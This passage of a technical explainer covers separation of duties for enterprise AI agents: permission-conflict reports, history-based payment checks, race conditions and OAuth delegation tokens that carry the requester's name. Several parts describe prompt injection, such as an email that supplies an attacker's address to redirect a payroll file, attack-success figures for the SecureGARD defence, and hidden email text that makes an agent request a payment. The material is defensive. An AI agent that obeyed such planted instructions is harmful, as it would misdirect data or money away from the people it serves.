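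The rules can also miss conflicts in ordinary employees' access. 365 Community's *D365FO Security Myth* argues that comparing duties leaves gaps and that companies should check each item a user can access. Administrators can give a role individual permissions without the duty that normally contains them, so a role could presumably allow payments without including the duty named in the rule.

Dynamics 365 doesn't supply a finished set of rules for each company either. Dynamics Communities' *Segregation of Duties Reporting in Dynamics Finance & Operations* warns that the software can't identify a risk nobody has configured, and that overly broad rules produce many exceptions. It also recommends including service accounts and access through groups when a company maps its activities to duties.

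Microsoft Entra has a separate check for access packages, which are bundles of access that people can request. *Configure separation of duties checks for an access package in entitlement management* explains that an administrator can mark one package as incompatible with another, but that each setting works in only one direction. If only the payments package lists the supplier package as incompatible, someone with the supplier package can't request the payments package, but someone with the payments package can still request the supplier package. People who already have both keep them, but an administrator can download a list of their names.

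Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* recommends these packages for agents too and mentions separation-of-duties checks as a benefit. But Microsoft doesn't allow agent identities to receive application roles or SAP roles through a package. If the purchasing agent needs payment rights in SAP, an administrator has to grant them some other way, and the separation-of-duties checks may not cover those rights.

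SAP's risk analysis can filter accounts by type, so an account-level report could omit the purchasing agent. *Risk Analysis*, an SAP support article, describes a fault in which the software ignored this filter and included accounts of other types. In a forum thread, *SAP GRC AC 10*, Georgescu describes a system in which a setting, apparently for risk analysis, was set to "Dialog", SAP's account type for people who log in directly. One forum post is weak evidence of how common this is, but an administrator should check the filter before trusting a report with no conflicts. SafePaaS, which sells access-control software, says a company's SAP rules should explicitly include AI roles and technical users. Including them would raise the count in the 40-person example from zero to one.

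Oracle's *Comparative Review of Segregation of Duties (SoD) Analysis Capabilities* describes how Oracle's Access Governance can use its own rules or those a company already has in Oracle's risk management software. Both sets of rules are meant to stop users from gaining conflicting permissions. SailPoint planned to overhaul its separation-of-duties feature in the second half of 2026.

Some rules are specifically for agents. *Conflict Rules Configuration*, from a tool for financial firms that use Microsoft's Power Platform, has 14 default rules. For example, they stop people from approving their own changes to an agent or approving a connection they created. Such rules would make it harder for Dana to publish an unsafe agent unnoticed, but none of them compares what the agent's account can do in the accounting system with who may run the agent.

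A company could do part of the person-level check with products it already has by putting each agent's users in a group. Okta's *Understand separation of duties conflicts* describes rules that flag anyone who belongs to groups on two lists. If one list contains the group of payments agent users and the other contains the group of supplier clerks, Okta would flag the three clerks whom the administrator forgot to remove.

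This doesn't work for the original purchasing agent, because permission to run it already gives a person both operations, so there is no second group to compare. Li and colleagues found the same limitation in mutually exclusive roles. If one role contains every permission on the list, no exclusion between roles can enforce the rule. The company would have to treat membership of the purchasing agent's group as a conflict by itself.

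### False alarms and missed conflicts

A calculation based on permissions reports some conflicts that nobody could exploit. Suppose the payment tool accepts only suppliers on a list that only the head of procurement can change. Alice can ask the purchasing agent to create a shell company, but the agent can't pay it until the head of procurement adds it to the list. The report still includes Alice and her 39 colleagues because their reach contains both permissions.

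A cap on payments makes the conflict less serious but doesn't remove it. An instruction to the agent not to pay new suppliers shouldn't count as a limit unless the tool or the accounting system enforces it, because the model might not follow it.

An approval prompt stops Alice only if somebody else answers it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) mentions approval fatigue, which may turn even that person's approval into a formality. A company should therefore keep the conflict in the report and record the approval next to it.

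The calculation also flags people who are allowed to hold both permissions under a dynamic rule. Determining whether they have broken that rule requires checking the steps they have taken.

Missed conflicts are more dangerous because nothing in the report draws attention to them. If the company doesn't know about an agent, that agent's users can do more than the report shows. A mistake in matching tools to operations can have an even larger effect. If somebody forgets that "click_control" can release payments, and the company relies on tool names instead of the account's role, all 40 conflicts disappear from the report, whereas leaving one person off the audience list hides only one.

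It therefore makes sense for a company to group conflicts by agent, since 40 entries with one cause need only one investigation, and to rank agents with high payment limits and many users near the top. Indirect links between agents can rank lower until somebody tests them. Parisel's method deliberately includes every action of every agent that another agent can influence, and Parisel cautions that such a link doesn't prove that one agent can command the other.

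The company should also list agents whose tools nobody has matched to operations and mark them as unknown rather than conflict-free. A report of no conflicts among 30 agents is much less reassuring if nobody has examined 12 of them.

The results can quickly become outdated. A new tool, a change of login or an extra member of a chat channel can each create a conflict without any change to Alice's own account. Parisel recommends repeating the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval arrangements change. The person-level check should also be repeated when an agent's audience or editors change.

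## How can a conflict be caught during or after the work?

If the company lets Bob both create suppliers and release payments, a list of his permissions can't show whether he has paid a supplier he created. To enforce a dynamic rule, software has to check the record of who took each earlier step before it allows the next one.

### A history attached to each item

Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed attaching a short expression to each item, listing the steps it must go through. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gives the example of a cheque. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the cheque:

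prepare: clerk; approve: supervisor; issue: clerk

As people complete the steps, their names replace the roles. After Tom has prepared the voucher and Dick has approved it, the expression becomes:

prepare: Tom; approve: Dick; issue: clerk

All three names must differ, so the software stops Tom from issuing the cheque even though he is a clerk. Harry, another clerk, can issue it. Paper forms already worked this way, because the signatures stayed on the form. A database usually keeps its history in a separate audit trail, which the software that approves the next step may not check.

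A bank account can go through thousands of transactions, so requiring a different person for each would stop work. Sandhu therefore keeps a full history only for short-lived items such as vouchers. For an account, the software keeps a few important entries, such as who opened it, which is enough to stop Dick from approving cheques for an account he created. The example company's rule has the same form, with supplier records that last for years and short-lived payments, so when Bob asks for a payment, the software has to look up who created the supplier record.

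Nash and Poland (1990), in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, suggested a simpler rule, under which people may perform an operation on an item if they have permission for that type of operation and have performed no other operation on it. Each item carries a label with one space per type of operation, and the software fills in a user ID as each is performed. Nash and Poland thought real purchasing departments needed this flexibility. A purchasing officer with nothing to do will normally help enter a backlog of invoices, but never verifies one they entered.

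Simon and Zurko later sorted these rules into five types. They would affect Bob differently:

| Type of rule | What it restricts | Could Bob create a supplier and pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The roles a person may hold | No, because he couldn't hold both roles |
| Simple dynamic | The roles a person may use at the same time | Yes, if he leaves one role before using the other |
| Object-based | Any second action by the same person on the same item | No, if payments count as actions on the supplier, but he couldn't correct its phone number either |
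| Operational | Roles that together cover every step of a process | Yes, as long as he can't also approve invoices |
| History-based | One person taking every step of a task on the same item or group of items | No, if the company defines the task as creating a supplier and paying it |

A history-based rule suits the company best because it blocks only the forbidden combination.

### The check on one supplier

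The check itself is short:

1. Identify the person making the request, the operation and the supplier it affects.
2. Look up which operations conflict with it. For "release payment", the conflicting operation is "create supplier".
3. Search the supplier's history for a conflicting operation by the same person.
4. If there is one, refuse the request. Otherwise, carry out the operation and add it to the history.

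Let H be the history, a set of entries (person, operation, supplier), and let C be the set of forbidden pairs of operations. A request (p, o, s) passes if H contains no entry (p, o′, s) with {o, o′} in C.

Suppose Bob asks the purchasing agent to create a caterer's supplier record on Monday, and a payment to the caterer is due on Thursday. Erin, another payments clerk, can also release payments. The result on Thursday depends on whose name the software records for work done through the agent:

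| Thursday's request | If the software records the service account | If the software records the requester |
|---|---|---|
| Bob asks the agent to pay | Refused | Refused |
| Erin asks the agent to pay | Refused | Allowed |
| Bob logs in and pays the caterer himself | Allowed | Refused |

The right-hand column is correct in all three cases. Both columns follow the same steps, so a better algorithm wouldn't fix the errors in the left-hand column. Sandhu said in 1990 that systems must record user identities "with guaranteed correctness" and complained that commercial access-control products couldn't do so. The next section covers how the requester's name can reach the check securely.

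The history also has to last longer than one run of the agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes judging each step by the path the agent has taken so far. For example, a rule can block a high-risk agent from taking an external action unless a human approval appears earlier in the path. Its agents also share a ledger, but the ledger is organised by active task. Bob's requests on Monday and Thursday are separate tasks, so a check limited to the current task would miss the conflict. Attaching the history to the supplier, as Sandhu does, and as Nash and Poland do, with their items, avoids this problem.

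### Two runs at once

Suppose the company also forbids anyone from both changing a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier. Bob opens two chats with the agent, asking it to change the bank details in one and make a payment in the other. Both runs check the supplier's history at the same moment, find no conflict, and go ahead. The history then contains a violation that neither check could have found. Bob could do this by accident, since people often run several agents at once.

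Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because something changes between the check and the action that relies on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies such flaws in agents and tests, among other remedies, fusing the checking and acting tools into one so the agent can't pause between them. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combining this with rewritten prompts and monitoring reduced the rate of these flaws in executed runs from 12% to 8%. That is a modest improvement, and fusing tools wouldn't by itself solve Bob's case, because his two runs could each call the fused tool at the same moment.

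The software has to treat the search, the operation and the new history entry as one indivisible (atomic) unit. While it handles one request about a supplier, any other request about that supplier waits. Bob's payment would then wait until the change of bank details was in the history, and the check would refuse the payment. A database can do this by locking the supplier's record. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar condition for agents: the final check and the action must be in sequence with all incoming events, so that no relevant change can occur between them.

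This is harder if the history is in one application and the payment happens in another, because a lock in the first doesn't cover the second. The checking software could instead enter the payment in the history as "pending", which would block conflicting requests, and then send it to the accounting system. If no reply arrives, the pending entry should stay until somebody finds out whether the payment went through, because the reply may have been lost after the money left. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, count an operation as complete only when the target system returns a matching receipt, and they don't treat a missing receipt as a refusal.

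### Changes after approval

A history can list the right person for every step and still be misleading if the item changes between steps. Suppose Frank approves a $900 invoice from the caterer. Somebody then changes the caterer's bank account, and Erin releases the payment. The history still shows Frank's approval, but he never saw the new account.

In a scheme Nash and Poland described in 1990, when somebody changes data that an earlier step depended on, the software resets that step to "not yet executed", and someone has to do it again.

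Bhadane and colleagues apply the idea to agents. In their example, an AI agent that handles insurance claims may approve those below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment goes out. Their controller has stored every fact and rule the approval relied on. The new estimate changes one of those facts, so the controller withdraws permission to pay and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. Changing the estimate back to $4,800 wouldn't restore the old approval. The approval would have remained valid if the change to the claim had been unrelated to those facts and rules.

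In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the controller identified 15 approvals that later changes had made invalid. It stopped 14 of the affected actions before they took effect and arranged compensation for the other. The comparison system missed all 15, but it was deliberately designed never to revisit an approval. The paper doesn't claim that its controller is better than one that simply rechecks just before acting, and it acknowledges that rechecking the amount would have caught the $7,200 claim. Rechecking the amount wouldn't have caught the caterer's new bank account, because the amount stayed at $900.

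A company can get much of this protection by tying each approval to its exact content. When Frank approves the invoice, the software computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the supplier, bank account, invoice number and amount. It computes the fingerprint again just before payment, and a difference in any of those fields voids the approval. Somebody has to choose the fields carefully, because including the caterer's phone number would void approvals unnecessarily, and leaving out the bank account would let someone change it after approval without voiding the approval.

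Each approval should also work only once. Otherwise an agent that retries after an error could pay the caterer twice with one approval. Zhu and Wang's system issues a single-use ticket for each approved action and compares the ticket with the target system's current state when the agent uses it.

### Different tools with the same effect

Bob might have the agent create a supplier by calling a dedicated tool, filling in a form, or importing a spreadsheet. If the history records the import as "import file", Thursday's check won't find a "create supplier" entry. The permission check described earlier depended only on what each tool could do, but for this check the software has to translate each call into a business operation as it happens, based on the form or file involved.

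Zhu and Wang's system translates every request into a standard description of its effect, including who is acting, on what, and in what quantity. Their test set-up covers 12 kinds of effect through five interfaces, including graphical screens, command lines and MCP servers, for 60 routes in all. The same effect gets the same decision on every route, but an approval for one route doesn't work on another, because the second may fill in different default values. The system protects only listed routes, so a spreadsheet import that someone forgot to list would be unprotected.

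Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, translate calls from different tools into shared actions and add rules about the facts each action needs. A rule can state that an action requires a fact, makes it true, makes it false, or can reveal it. Their system then puts each proposed call into one of three categories:

- **Forbidden:** the call goes beyond the user's request or the agent's authority.
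- **Waiting:** the call is within bounds, but a required fact is missing.
- **Ready:** the system has verified every required fact.

In one example, a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora. An email the agent reads gives an attacker's address as hers and describes it as already verified. Sending the file requires a verified recipient, and text in an email can't verify one, so the system holds the call. The agent then looks Dora up in the contacts, the addresses don't match, and the system forbids the call.

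A payment could similarly wait until the system verifies that someone other than the requester created the supplier. SecureGARD can't yet enforce this across Bob's two requests because it keeps its facts for only one task at a time. Xiong and colleagues also note that its rules don't cover richer dependencies between actions.

The table below shows how SecureGARD performed against prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material the agent reads. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a fairly old model, and were tested on three sets of tasks. Each cell gives the figure without any defence, then with SecureGARD.

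| Test set | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 27.3% → 0% | 67.4% → 58.8% | 37.3% → 61.6% |
| ASB | 49.1% → 0% | 51.7% → 34.8% | 37.7% → 32.5% |
| AgentDyn | 50.0% → 0% | 46.7% → 20.0% | 35.7% → 22.5% |

No attack succeeded with a newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash, either. Xiong and colleagues also repeated the AgentDojo test with four random seeds, and no attack succeeded in any of the 1,908 attacked runs. But SecureGARD could also prevent agents from completing much of their ordinary work. On AgentDyn, whose environments change during the task, the newer model completed 73.3% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 26.7% with SecureGARD.

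The translation into shared actions mainly helped the agent complete tasks. When Xiong and colleagues removed it, the agent's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks fell by 34.1 percentage points without attacks and 29.3 points under attack. Removing the rule that every change must serve the user's original goal weakened security the most, and 1.7% of attacks then succeeded. That rule wouldn't stop Bob, because paying the caterer is his goal.

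The zero in the table is also less reassuring for separation of duties than for prompt injection. None of the attacks reached its final aim, but in 26 of 477 attacked runs the agent carried out an action that served the attacker. A single action can be enough to violate separation of duties, as when Bob pays a supplier he created.

Someone also has to write the rules and test them. With only its initial rules, SecureGARD let 4.3% of the ASB attacks succeed. That fell to zero after training runs on AgentDojo added 24 more rules. A company would need a similar process to find the ways its own tools can create a supplier.

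### Why the check belongs outside the model

The model may not have the facts it needs to follow an instruction such as "never pay a supplier for the person who created it", even though writing one would be easier. On Thursday, it may have no access to Monday's chat, and it can't infer that Bob created the supplier through his own login. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) identifies the same weakness in rules that rely on information the model doesn't see, and recommends leaving the task to the model and compliance to a separate layer with access to the organisation's records. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* also puts enforcement outside the model, with single-use approvals tied to the exact content that will run.

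A check inside the agent's own program is better than an instruction but still fragile. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* calls this the structurally weakest arrangement, because the same fault can disable both the agent and the check, and the same team changes both under the same pressure. Dana might switch off the check while fixing something else. Sandhu proposed that when programs make decisions automatically, the preparing, approving and issuing steps should be separate programs, and no single programmer should be able to change all three. By the same logic, Dana shouldn't be able to edit both the purchasing agent and the check on it.

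The agent also shouldn't be able to bypass the check. In the design from Bhadane and colleagues, a separate connector holds the login to the target system, and the agent never does. The connector must get current permission from the controller before each important action.

A company could put the check in a gateway between its agents and the accounting system, but if Bob paid the caterer through his own login, the payment wouldn't pass through the gateway. The gateway would need a feed of the transactions people make directly, and it still couldn't block them. The accounting system is a better place for the check if it can receive the requester's name, since it handles payments made by both agents and people.

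Wherever the check runs, the company must decide what happens when it is unavailable. *Five Primitives* warns that refusing every action during an outage turns a technical fault into a stoppage. Such a stoppage is probably acceptable for supplier payments, because clerks can still log in and pay urgent bills themselves, provided the accounting system checks those payments too.

### When nobody can take the last step

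A strict rule can also block legitimate work. Suppose the company wants three different people to create a supplier, approve its invoice and release the payment. Erin is on holiday, which leaves these people:

| Step | Who has permission |
|---|---|
| Create supplier | Alice, Bob |
| Approve invoice | Frank |
| Release payment | Bob |

On Monday, Bob asks the agent to create the caterer's record. The history is empty, so the check allows it. Frank approves the invoice. On Thursday, nobody can pay it, because Bob created the supplier and neither Alice nor Frank has permission to release payments. If Alice had created the supplier, Bob could have paid the invoice.

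*Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Authorization Systems* (Wang and Li, 2010) studies whether a given set of people can complete a process without breaking its rules, which it calls the workflow satisfiability problem. In this example, there are two ways to assign people to the steps, and only one works. The software could have avoided Monday's dead end by checking whether anyone would be left for the remaining steps if Bob took the first one.

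*Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* (Wang and Li, 2007), an earlier version of the paper, proves that the problem is NP-complete, even when the only rules are that certain steps need different people. As with static rules, large cases can be slow to solve, but the hard cases in the proof have many more steps than people, which is rare in a company. With three steps and 40 people, there are at most 64,000 assignments, and a computer can try them all almost instantly.

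Other rules can make a dead end harder to spot. *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* (2021) gives a purchasing example that combines separation of duty with "binding of duty", which requires the same person to take two steps. Wang and Li also allow rules about how people are related, which make the general problem harder to solve. For example, a company could require that the person who pays a supplier isn't married to the person who created the supplier's record, since spouses are more likely to collude.

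Wang and Li call a process resilient if it can still finish when up to a certain number of people are away. With Erin on holiday, the company can't lose any of the other three. Without Alice, for example, Bob would have to create the supplier, and nobody could pay it.

Nash and Poland warned that people will break a rule that stops work whenever a colleague goes to lunch, for instance by "borrowing" passwords. Bob could similarly ask a colleague to type his request to the agent. Nash and Poland suggest letting another authorised person redo the earlier step and take responsibility for it. Alice could check the caterer's details and replace Bob as the creator, after which Bob could pay. Sandhu suggests something similar but keeps the original name in the audit trail. Either approach preserves separation of duties only if Alice actually examines the caterer.

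### Matching the logs afterwards

If the accounting system can't receive the requester's name, the company can still look for conflicts after the fact. The agent platform's log names the requester and the accounting system's log records the transaction, so an analyst can join the two:

| Day | Agent platform's log | Accounting system's log | Joined record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Bob, run 812, call 3: create supplier | Service account, transaction 5501: created supplier 417 | Bob created supplier 417 |
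| Thursday | Bob, run 857, call 2: release payment | Service account, transaction 5960: paid supplier 417 | Bob paid supplier 417 |

The analyst then groups the joined records by supplier and looks for one person who performed both duties in a forbidden combination. Payments Bob makes through his own login have to go into the same list under his name. Simon and Zurko caution that a system can't be certain it has linked all of one person's accounts, so an administrator has to verify this separately. In the earlier example of 200 suppliers a year, a complete join would reduce the 200 reported conflicts to the four real ones.

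Matching transactions to the agent's calls is most reliable if the agent's connector writes the run and call numbers into a reference field on each transaction. Otherwise, the analyst has to match entries by time, operation and amount. If Bob and Erin each ask the agent to pay $900 in the same minute, the analyst may not be able to tell who requested which payment. A transaction with no matching call also deserves attention, because somebody may have used the service account's login outside the agent platform.

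OpenAI documents a log that could supply one side of the join. It records the start and end of each run and each call to a connected app. OpenAI may deliver the same event more than once, so the analyst has to remove duplicates by event ID to avoid counting one payment as two.

According to the same document, 99% of events reach the log within 30 minutes. If Bob's payment goes out at 10:02, the entry will probably be there by 10:32, but an instant bank transfer would be finished well before then. The join can therefore detect the conflict but can't prevent the payment. According to *Five Primitives*, any authorisation decision has to come before the effect, because a later one can only report what happened.

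The delay matters less if the money doesn't leave immediately. A company that sends its payments to the bank at 6 p.m. could usually cancel Bob's 10:02 payment in time, though perhaps not one from 5:50. It could also hold every payment made through the agent until the matching log entry arrives. A fixed 30-minute hold would release any payment whose entry took longer than that to arrive.

Joining logs becomes harder when agents call other agents. *Auditable Agents* (2026) observes that systems often record what carried out an action more reliably than the chain of delegation behind it. If Bob asks the supplier agent for a payment and it passes the request to the payments agent, the payment's log entry may name the supplier agent as the requester. The analyst can trace the payment to Bob only if the payments agent's run has a link to the supplier agent's run.

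## How can the requester's identity reach the system that decides?

Matching two logs identifies the requester only after the payment has gone out. To refuse Alice's payment beforehand, the accounting system has to receive her name with the request, in a form the agent can't alter. A delegation token can carry her name this way, because it is a signed credential that names both the requester and the agent acting for them.

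### A token with two names

OAuth doesn't fit agents well in its basic form. *AI Identity* explains that companies which apply it unchanged end up either letting the agent replay the user's own token, which hides the agent, or giving it a broad static key, which hides the user. An extension from 2020, also known as RFC 8693, offers a way out. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program can trade one token for another that suits the system it wants to call. When Alice uses the purchasing agent, the new token might contain this:

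```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "exp": 1798761600,
  "scope": "suppliers payments",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
}
```

The token's subject field, "sub", names Alice as the requester, and its actor field, "act", names the agent. The other fields give the service that issued the token, the system it is for, its expiry time and the kinds of work it covers. The issuer signs the token, so replacing Alice's name with Bob's would invalidate the signature.

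The token gets from Alice's login to the accounting system's decision like this:

1. Alice logs in, and the company's login service gives the agent platform a token with her name.
2. The platform sends that token back to the login service together with one that identifies the agent, and asks for access to the accounting system.
3. The login service verifies both tokens. Alice's may include a "may_act" field that names who can act for her, in which case the service can refuse any other agent.
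4. The login service issues the token shown above. These tokens can be very short-lived, and one example from Jones and colleagues lasts a minute.
5. The agent sends the token to the accounting system with its request to release a payment.
6. The accounting system verifies the signature, recipient and expiry time, and uses the two names to decide.

If the platform sends only Alice's token in step 2, the new token can't name the agent. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the accounting system can't distinguish the agent from Alice. Separation of duties still works, since the system receives the requester's name, but the log doesn't show that an agent was involved and the system can't set a separate limit on the agent's actions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends moving to tokens with two identities for this reason. Even when the platform sends both tokens, the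 login service's policy determines whether the new one includes both names, so an administrator should check a real token before relying on both being there.

Step 3 is also easy to get wrong. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a gateway that a large company runs between its agents and dozens of Model Context Protocol servers. The most common misconfiguration the paper reports involves the recipient field. Alice's first token is addressed to the agent, because she logged in there, and the exchange fails if the login service expects a token addressed to the gateway.

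### Both must be allowed

The word "payments" in the token doesn't mean that Alice may release payments. As *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out, OAuth scopes limit what a program may do for a user but don't define what the user may do. The accounting system has to look that up itself. The usual rule is to allow an operation only if both the requester and the agent may perform it:

allowed operations = permissions(requester) ∩ permissions(agent)

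| Request | May the requester do it? | May the agent do it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks the purchasing agent to create a supplier | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Alice asks the purchasing agent to release a payment | No | Yes | Refused |
| Bob asks the purchasing agent to release a payment | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Bob asks a supplier-only agent to release a payment | Yes | No | Refused |

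Microsoft states that in Dataverse, the data service behind many of its business applications, software working on a user's behalf can do something only if the software's account and the user both have the necessary privilege. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in that company's workflow software, where an agent that runs as a "dynamic user" gets only the requester's roles that also appear on the agent's own list.

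The both-must-be-allowed rule changes the earlier count of people with conflicts, because under it an agent can never give a requester access they don't already have. In the example of 40 people who could each create and pay a supplier through one agent, the person-level count falls to zero without the company narrowing the agent's account or limiting who can use it. An account-level report would still show one conflict, on the agent's account, which is harmless only while the account never acts without a requester.

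If Bob holds both permissions, both of his requests still pass the permission check. But the token sent to the accounting system includes his name each time, so a history check can refuse the second request.

### A separate identity for each agent

Much of the advice to companies focuses on identifying the agent rather than the requester. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent and warns against sharing one service account among several. It also recommends organisation-wide policies that stop agents from taking on roles meant for human operators.

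If each agent has its own identity and the supplier agent starts creating hundreds of false records, an investigator can tell from the log which agent did it, and an administrator can shut that agent off while the payments agent keeps working. The damage also stays within the supplier agent's own permissions.

Separate identities for agents have become common, at least on Microsoft's platforms. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reported in November 2026 that every new agent in Copilot Studio gets its own identity, with no way to opt out. That month, Microsoft (2026) said organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, the agent-monitoring product it launched in May.

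Giving each agent its own identity does not by itself separate duties, because one person can still direct two agents. If Alice uses the supplier agent and then the payments agent, the accounting system's log shows both agents' names but not hers.

Microsoft's *Secured and Governed your AI Agents* lists "Separate duties" as a step in giving an agent its own identity in Dataverse. The phrase there means distinguishing the agent's activity from that of people and ordinary software. An administrator who reads it in the accounting sense could easily conclude that giving the agent its own identity solves Alice's problem.

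Microsoft also requires a human sponsor for every agent. An auditor can ask the sponsor about the agent, but if Dana sponsors both agents, her name doesn't help show that Alice directed them.

### Microsoft, AWS and Oracle

The big vendors can all carry the requester's name to another system, but they put it in different places.

| Method | Requester's name | Agent's name |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | "sub" | "act" |
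| Microsoft's Entra Agent ID | "oid" | "azp" or "appid" |
| AWS's pattern for Cognito, its login service | "onBehalfOf" | "sub" |
| Oracle's identity propagation | Username in the token | Not part of the steps Oracle describes |

The Cognito pattern reverses the OAuth one by putting the agent's identity, not the requester's, in "sub". An accounting system that reads the requester from "sub" in a Cognito token will therefore record the agent's name for both Alice's and Bob's requests, so its records won't distinguish them, as with a shared account. AWS describes the pattern as a custom extension, not a built-in feature of Cognito.

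AWS's main product for passing along the requester's identity is AgentCore Identity. The agent presents the user's token and receives its own token containing the user's details, so it never takes on the user's login. AgentCore keeps tokens for outside applications in a vault, sorted by agent and by user, to prevent an agent working for Alice from using Bob's token.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID platform became generally available in April 2026, according to the release note reproduced in Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026). Microsoft documents three ways for an agent to log in: on behalf of a user, as itself, or through a user account that belongs to the agent. Only a token for work on behalf of a user identifies a requester. The token for an agent's own user account has the type "user", just as Alice's would, so a target system that checks only the type would treat the agent as a person.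 Microsoft provides another field in which the code 13 marks an agent's user account.

Dataverse agent users, which let an administrator give an agent's Entra identity its own security roles in Dataverse, have rolled out more slowly. Microsoft's release plan scheduled the preview for May 2026 and general availability for June, but the company still described them as a public preview in August. Microsoft's *Create users* says preview features aren't meant for production use.

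A company can already record both the requester and the calling software in Dataverse through its general feature for acting on a user's behalf. The software adds Alice's user ID to its request, and Dataverse stores her name under "createdby" and the software's account under "createdonbehalfby". An analyst could easily mix up the two labels. This method also offers less protection than a signed delegation token, because the user ID doesn't prove that Alice asked for anything and Dataverse relies on the calling software to supply the right one.

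Oracle tested its method with a user who could run an integration but had no access to personnel records. The user asked an agent for an employee's email address. The agent called Oracle's integration service, which took the username from the incoming token and made a new token for the Fusion business applications. Fusion looked up that user's permissions and refused the request. Alice's payment should fail the same way, even with an integration service in between.

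The method has two weaknesses for an auditor. The tokens pass on only the username, so Fusion's records may not distinguish the agent's work from Alice's own. If the integration service and Fusion have separate user directories, Oracle also requires each person to have the same username in both, so the company has to make sure that a username such as "asmith" belongs to the same person in each directory.

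Standards for agents are still at an early stage. Several exist only as internet drafts, which are proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that lapse unless somebody renews them. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across several kinds of token, which existing specifications don't define. Its first version expired on 1 November 2026. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines existing OAuth extensions into one design that includes evidence of the user's consent. Another proposal, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would identify the specific agent when a user gives consent, but it has expired. For now, a company that connects products from different vendors has to check which field identifies the requester.

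### Runs with no requester

Suppose the purchasing agent pays all approved invoices at 2 a.m. Nobody is logged in, so there is no fresh token for anybody.

OAuth does allow a program to keep working after the user has left. Jones and colleagues note that a login service can issue a refresh token, which the program can later trade for new access. Dana could authorise the nightly run once, and every payment would go out with her as the subject. But she wouldn't have requested any particular payment, and may not have heard of the caterer, so the company would in effect be lending out the builder's login again, though with her authorisation on record.

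It is more honest to let the agent act as itself. Microsoft recommends this for scheduled tasks, and the gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe enforces it by refusing to give an unattended program any token that names a user. A nightly job then can't act as Bob. But the rule that both the requester and the agent must be allowed to take an action has no requester to check, so only the agent's permissions determine what it can do.

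Those permissions should therefore cover only one side of each forbidden combination. An account for the 2 a.m. run could release payments but not create suppliers. People who can influence the run could still get around this separation. If Alice can create a supplier and also add invoices to the approved list, she can register her shell company as a supplier, and the agent will pay its invoices overnight without any instruction from her. The person-level check should include anyone who can edit the schedule or its inputs.

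The company could also have the agent prepare the payments overnight and wait for Bob to approve them in the morning. Microsoft suggests such approvals for high-impact actions. If the login service issues the payment token when Bob approves, he becomes the token's subject, and a history check can stop him from approving payments to suppliers he created. But urgent payments have to wait for Bob, and he might approve 60 payments at once without reading any.

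### A chat channel with several requesters

A delegation token has one main subject, even when several people in a conversation contribute to the request. Alice writes in the finance channel that the new caterer needs setting up. Bob replies that the invoice has arrived and gives the amount. Erin, the other payments clerk, adds "go ahead and pay it", and the agent pays the invoice.

The simplest approach is to treat the person whose message triggered the operation, here Erin, as the requester. The platform should record the message's sender as the requester rather than let the language model choose, because the model might pick the wrong person or follow a message that tells it whose name to use.

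This is reasonable if Erin knows what she is agreeing to. She is allowed to release payments, and she has decided to release this one. But Bob supplied all the details, and Erin may have assumed someone else had checked them. If Bob created the supplier, a history check will still allow the payment, because the token names Erin.

A stricter platform could send Erin a private message with the supplier, bank account and amount, and request the token only after she logs in and confirms. This would make her decision clearer but wouldn't ensure that she investigates the caterer. On services such as Slack, where an agent can't pause for a login, she would also have to log in outside the channel.

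Checking the permissions of everyone in the conversation would be safer still, but rarely practical. Alice can't release payments, so her first message would block Erin's legitimate request.

### Chains of agents

Suppose Alice asks the supplier agent to set up and pay the caterer, and it passes the payment to the payments agent. With each exchange, the login service can keep Alice as the subject and place the earlier agent inside the current one:

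```
"sub": "alice",
"act": {
  "sub": "payments-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "supplier-agent" }
}
```

The accounting system refuses the payment because Alice isn't allowed to release it. The number of agents in between makes no difference as long as every exchange keeps her name. If the supplier agent calls the payments agent under its own identity, the accounting system doesn't receive her name and can't check her permissions.

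Jones and colleagues require the target system to base its decision only on the subject and the current actor, and to treat the earlier agents in the token as "informational only". Suppose Bob asks the supplier agent to read an email, and hidden text in the email causes the agent to request a payment. Bob and the payments agent are both permitted to release payments, so the accounting system allows it. The rule doesn't take into account that the supplier agent has no such permission.

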